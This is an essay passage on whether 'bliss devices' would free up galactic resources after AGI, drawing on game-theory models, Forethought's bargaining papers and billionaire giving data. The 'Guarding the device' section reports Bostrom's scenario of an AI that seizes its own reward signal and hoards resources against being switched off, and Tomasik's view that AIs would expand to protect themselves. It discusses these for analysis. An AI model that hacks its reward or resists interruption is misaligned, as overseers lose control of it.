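The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller applies a similar idea to whole species. In *Runaway consumerism explains the Fermi Paradox* (2006), he suggests that nobody has heard from intelligent aliens because they became addicted to computer games. Evolved minds pursue signs of survival and reproduction, such as tasty food and attractive mates, and technology is better at faking these signs than at supplying the real thing. Miller calls this the Great Temptation. He expects most intelligent species to spend more and more time on pleasure and less on their children until they die out. But if self-control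 runs in families, those who resist will have more descendants, who will come to regard virtual entertainment, drugs and contraception with horror. He thought this was already happening among religious fundamentalists and anti-consumerist activists.

Miller's essay is a short provocation and contains no data on who has children. His mechanism also depends on births, whereas a controller who lives for a million years needs no descendants to keep her galaxy. His idea that pleasure stops people from competing still applies, but only to those who neglect everything else. Someone who uses the device in the evenings can still compete during the day.

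Losing the acceptors would be good if the people who remained cared about others. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a similar argument in 2013. *Should we expect the future to be good?* (Crawford 2024) reconstructs it in three steps: the people who care most about the distant future will have the most influence over it; their values will be only modestly worse than Christiano's, by his own standards; so the future will probably be good. Christiano also expected desires about what happens to oneself to lose influence over time. If he is right, bliss would only speed up that decline.

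Crawford tests this with a model from evolutionary game theory. If x is a group's share of the population, f is the rate at which it spreads, and F is the average rate for everybody, then the share changes at the rate

x(f − F)

so any group that spreads faster than average gains ground. In one run, people who care about the future and share Christiano's values start at 1% of the population. With a rate of 1.5 against 1 for everyone else, they make up 60% after ten years. Crawford then adds a group of fanatics, who also care intensely about the future but want something terrible. They start at 0.2% with a rate of 1.8. Christiano's allies now peak at just over 20% and then decline, while the fanatics keep growing.

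Crawford picked these rates for illustration. He thinks it rather implausible that one fanatical group would stay ahead permanently, and just as implausible that Christiano's allies would always spread faster than every such group. This is a serious problem for premise 5, because fanatics are also likely to refuse the device. The device might take the easygoing controllers out of the competition and leave the altruists to face the fanatics alone.

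Crawford adds that people with no interest in the distant future can still change it drastically. They may be more willing to reshape institutions for their own benefit than altruists who worry about unforeseen consequences. For example, a controller about to enter permanent bliss might have her machines destroy anyone who ever approached her stars, so that nobody could disturb her. That would determine the fate of her galaxy for billions of years.

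### Three fates for 25 shares

When 25 of the 100 controllers accept the devices, each of the 100 still owns 1% of everything. That acceptance rate is higher than the rate for Nozick's machine among Weijers's students, but lower than the rate for the pleasure pill. The example assumes that the 25 would otherwise have used their shares entirely on themselves. Of the 75 who refuse, 15 would use all they own to help others, and 60 would use it for monuments, creeds or copies of themselves. The devices need too little energy to affect the totals.

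If the refusers seize the 25 shares and divide them equally, each ends up with one and a third shares, and the 15 helpers have 20 between them.

Suppose instead that the 25 put their shares in trust before they accept. Ten name the welfare of others as the purpose, ten name a creed or a monument, and five never get around to naming one.

Finally, the 25 might sell their shares in advance for guaranteed contentment. The most likely buyers are people who always have a use for more. Suppose these are the 15 helpers and 15 of the other refusers, and each buys the same amount.

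| | Helping others | Other uses | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the device | 15% | 85% | 0% |
| Shares seized | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Shares in trust | 25% | 70% | 5% |
| Shares sold | 27.5% | 72.5% | 0% |

Different assumptions could easily change the order. If the 60 are the better fighters and take everything, the amount that goes to helping others stays at 15%, and the fighting may destroy some of the rest. It also stays at 15% if none of the 25 names the welfare of others, or if collectors outbid the helpers for every share. In each of these cases, the 25 have stopped wanting anything for themselves, and the only other people better off are those who got their stars.

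The trust is the only arrangement that relies on what the acceptors themselves care about, but it needs someone to enforce it after they have lost interest. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) discusses the same difficulty between great powers, which have no higher authority to appeal to. If one side becomes confident that it could take nearly everything, it has a strong reason to break its word. One remedy is for both sides to grow in step, watch each other closely and retaliate against small violations. This would work poorly with a controller in bliss, who isn't growing and may not be watching. She would have to rely on AI systems that enforce an agreement even against their builders' wishes, which the essay also suggests, but nobody has yet built one that could be trusted with resources on the scale of a galaxy.

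### Selling a galaxy for guaranteed contentment

A sale can suit both sides because they want very different amounts of resources. In Forethought's example, most people have common-sense moral views that a single galaxy could satisfy, while a small group wants as much well-being as possible everywhere. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other reachable galaxy, both get almost everything they want. Someone content with a kilowatt can make an even better bargain, because they could also give up nearly all of the Milky Way.

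Ord's *Moral Trade* defines moral trade as an exchange after which both parties think the world is better or their moral obligations are better met. Selling a galaxy for contentment might be a moral trade only on the buyer's side. The buyer could want to fill the galaxy with happy people, while the seller just wants to feel good and be left alone.

Risk gives her another reason to sell. Long before anyone reaches the stars, she might hold a claim that has an even chance of bringing her 10,000 units of resources and an even chance of bringing her one. If her satisfaction rises with the logarithm of what she owns, a guaranteed amount G is as good to her as the gamble when

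ln G = ½ ln 10,000 + ½ ln 1

which gives G = 100. Forethought uses these figures to show why two rival powers should prefer a guaranteed 5,000 units each to a race for everything. But they also show what a sale could achieve. A buyer for whom twice as much is always twice as good values the claim at its average, about 5,000. Any guaranteed payment between 100 and 5,000 is therefore better for both of them than no deal.

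Contentment would widen this range further. Suppose each unit adds equally to her satisfaction up to 10 units, which are enough to run the device and everything around it, and further units add nothing. The gamble then gives her either 10 units' worth of satisfaction or one unit's worth, so it is as good to her as a guaranteed 5.5 units. If the buyer guarantees her 10 units, she is certain to get everything she wants, and he gives up about 0.2% of what the claim is worth to him.

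They have to make the deal before either of them knows how the gamble will turn out. Afterwards, she will either have the 10,000 units and not need a guarantee, or have lost and have nothing to trade. Forethought adds that people who bargain now might be satisfied with the things they urgently want. Once they are rich, they will already have those things, and may only want things that they would always like more of.

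People are also most likely to regret early deals. The seller would give up a galaxy for a mental state she has never experienced, years before anyone can build the device that produces it. She could protect herself by insisting that the sale be void if she still dislikes the device after a year, but the buyer would offer less for a galaxy he might have to give back.

The buyer could easily supply all the energy the seller is owed on the first day. A kilowatt for ten billion years comes to about 3 × 10^20 joules, which the Sun gives off in less than a millionth of a second. It is harder to make a promise about resources that nobody owns yet. Forethought notes that an escrow agent can't hold wealth that doesn't exist, and that it's unclear whether present courts would enforce such unusual contracts. The seller also has to trust that nobody will rob her once her contentment keeps her from noticing.

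If these problems could be solved, sales might be common. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* predicts that people who value extra resources less as they gain more will trade away most of what they have to people who value each extra unit equally. The second group would also be more willing to take risks, such as trading secure resources near Earth for distant ones that aliens may already occupy.

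The people who want the most would then buy the surplus, and many of them may be selfish. Forethought guesses that altruists are about ten times as common among people with linear preferences as among people in general, because few others currently care about anything on a cosmic scale. If one person in a hundred is an altruist, roughly one buyer in ten would be. But great wealth and long reflection could give many other people linear preferences, and altruists would then make up a smaller share of the buyers.

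A seller who cares at all about what happens to her galaxy could sell it to whichever buyer promised to use the largest part of it for an end she chose. Several buyers may compete for it, and once she has her 10 units, a higher price is no use to her. This would combine the sale with the trust, and even a faint concern for others would be enough to make her ask for such a promise.

### Guarding the device

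The kilowatt doesn't include whatever she might use to make sure nobody ever switches the device off. Nick Bostrom raises this problem for machines in *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI that controlled its own reward signal would have no further reason to do the task its makers set it, but it could still gather resources to make the reward last longer and to guard against interruption.

How much of a galaxy this would use depends on whether the owner cares about anything else. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone will disconnect her and that each unit of defence halves the remaining risk. The nth unit then lowers the risk by 0.01/2^n. If her bliss is worth a million to her and a unit used for other ends is worth 0.001, she buys the nth unit only when

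10,000/2^n ≥ 0.001

This is true up to the 23rd unit, so she stops there. If she places no value on other ends, she has no reason to stop, because each additional unit makes her slightly safer and she has no better use for it. A perfectly selfish wirehead could therefore use up a galaxy protecting herself, although a person with even a slight interest in anything beyond herself would use very little of it.

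Defence may also need far more than this if rivals respond to it. Twenty-three units might keep out burglars, but if another controller doubles his weapons whenever she doubles her shields, the risk might never fall.

Tomasik (2014) doubts that capable agents would wirehead. He argues that an agent that understands the world can predict the effects of faking its own rewards. If it judges those effects by its current goals, it will refuse, because it would stop pursuing them. It would rewrite its goals so that everything earned a perfect score only if it judged by the goals it would have afterwards. He calls his argument speculative and says he has heard of real AI systems that did wirehead.

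If Tomasik is right, AI systems that controlled resources would mostly refuse engineered contentment, and few of their shares would become available. He also expects sufficiently intelligent systems with almost any goal to have reasons to spread into space, partly to protect themselves. His argument applies less well to human controllers, because people don't always judge a temptation by the goals they had beforehand.

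A person in bliss may not behave like Bostrom's machine either. The machine acts on a prediction of its future reward, whereas people usually take precautions because they feel worried. Jo Cameron never panicked and often burned herself without noticing at first. A controller who felt perfectly safe might likewise ignore a real danger, and would feel no urge to keep adding defenses.

But she has to decide about the fortresses before she puts on the device, while she can still worry. Anyone about to become helpless for a billion years has good reason to be anxious, so she might order machines to keep building defences for as long as she lives, and they would continue even after she became calm. If an engineer wanted to free her galaxy, it would help to treat her anxiety before she makes that decision.

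The device would also make her easy to threaten. A rival who could reach the switch could demand every star she doesn't need, and she would probably hand them over, since she no longer wants them and badly wants the current to stay on. Forethought warns that altruists could similarly lose most of their resources, because they may be less willing than others to make threats. Putting the stars in a trust she couldn't revoke would help, because a rival would then gain nothing by threatening her.

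### What six per cent tells us

Satisfying a controller's selfish desires won't make her care about anyone else, even if she keeps control of the galaxy and needs almost none of it. In the earlier model of a desire that saturates, a better device does not change the weight she gives to other ends.

Giving by the very rich is some evidence of how large that weight is. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about 6% of the income their wealth could yield. It puts their total wealth at around $16 trillion and assumes a 5% annual return after inflation, so they could give away $800 billion a year without getting poorer. They give about $50 billion.

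Nobody records billionaires' giving as a separate total, so Forethought estimates it from a larger group. People with more than $30 million gave an estimated $190 billion in 2022. Billionaires own about a quarter of that group's wealth, so if they give in proportion to their wealth, they gave between $40 billion and $50 billion. The share of potential income this represents depends just as much on the assumed return on their wealth. At a 3% return, $50 billion would be about 10% of their potential income, and at 8% it would be about 4%.

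Billionaires spend only a minority of the other 94% on themselves. Forethought thinks that they probably reinvest most of their income, and that gifts might make up 20% to 50% of what they spend. On these figures, they spend between $50 billion and $200 billion a year on themselves and invest at least $550 billion. So when their spending on themselves levels off, most of the remaining money stays invested.

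Some of it may go to other people later, since many billionaires have promised to give away large sums during their lives or in their wills. Others keep their shares because selling would mean losing control of a company. Billionaires are also unusual, because someone who would have been content with $10 million could have stopped working long before reaching a billion. And none of them has been able to buy contentment itself. The 6% is therefore weak evidence about controllers who want nothing more for themselves, but it is a reason not to be confident that people with far more than they use will give away the rest.

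Such giving fits the earlier model in which people spend a fixed share on themselves however rich they become. Forethought adds that people rarely give a much larger share when they learn that charities do more good than they thought, as if a selfish part and a moral part of them had bargained over the money. If the galaxy owner is divided in the same way, the device might help after all. Her selfish part would want only a kilowatt, so her moral part, if she has one, could take the rest.

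### Shared ends, private ends and empty stars

Controllers who each care slightly about the same thing may still fail to support it. Forethought imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each values copies of herself a thousand times as much as a good that everybody wants, such as civilisations of happy people. Acting alone, each fills her galaxy with copies. If they all agree to produce the shared good instead, each gets a million times as much of it as she could have produced alone, so the outcome is a thousand times better by her own standards.

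The same reasoning applies to monuments or creeds that outlast a controller's selfish desires. If the 25 who accepted pooled their trusts, each would gain by giving up her private project whenever she valued the shared project more than a twenty-fifth as much as her own. A single ruler who owned everything would have nobody to pool with, so she would choose her own favourite project however slight her preference for it.

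Each member of such a group would prefer to keep her own project while the others contributed to the shared good. Governments usually deal with this by taxing everyone. Forethought had hoped that advanced AI would make voluntary agreements work instead, but found free-riding surprisingly hard to prevent. People might even alter their own minds to stop valuing the shared good, so that they could honestly decline to pay for it.

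Contented controllers may also pool their resources for something narrower than the good of everyone. In one of Forethought's examples, a nationalist values benefits to her nation a hundred times as much as benefits to the world. She can join a billion people who feel the same way or ten billion people with a more general concern for the world. The larger group is only ten times the size, so she joins the nationalists.

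Contentment could also leave a galaxy unused. The five controllers who never chose a purpose for their trusts don't object to helping others, but they no longer have any reason to start. Their planets will stay empty unless someone else takes charge of them.

A surplus also might not do more good than the selfishness it replaced. Forethought gives personal consumption a small positive value, because somebody enjoys it. It gives no value to leaving huge regions of space as nature reserves, and it counts the excessive punishment of wrongdoers as worse than nothing. People might cooperate to bring about either of these. By that ranking, it would be better for an owner to fill a galaxy with monuments than to be contented and leave it to people who would use it for excessive punishment.
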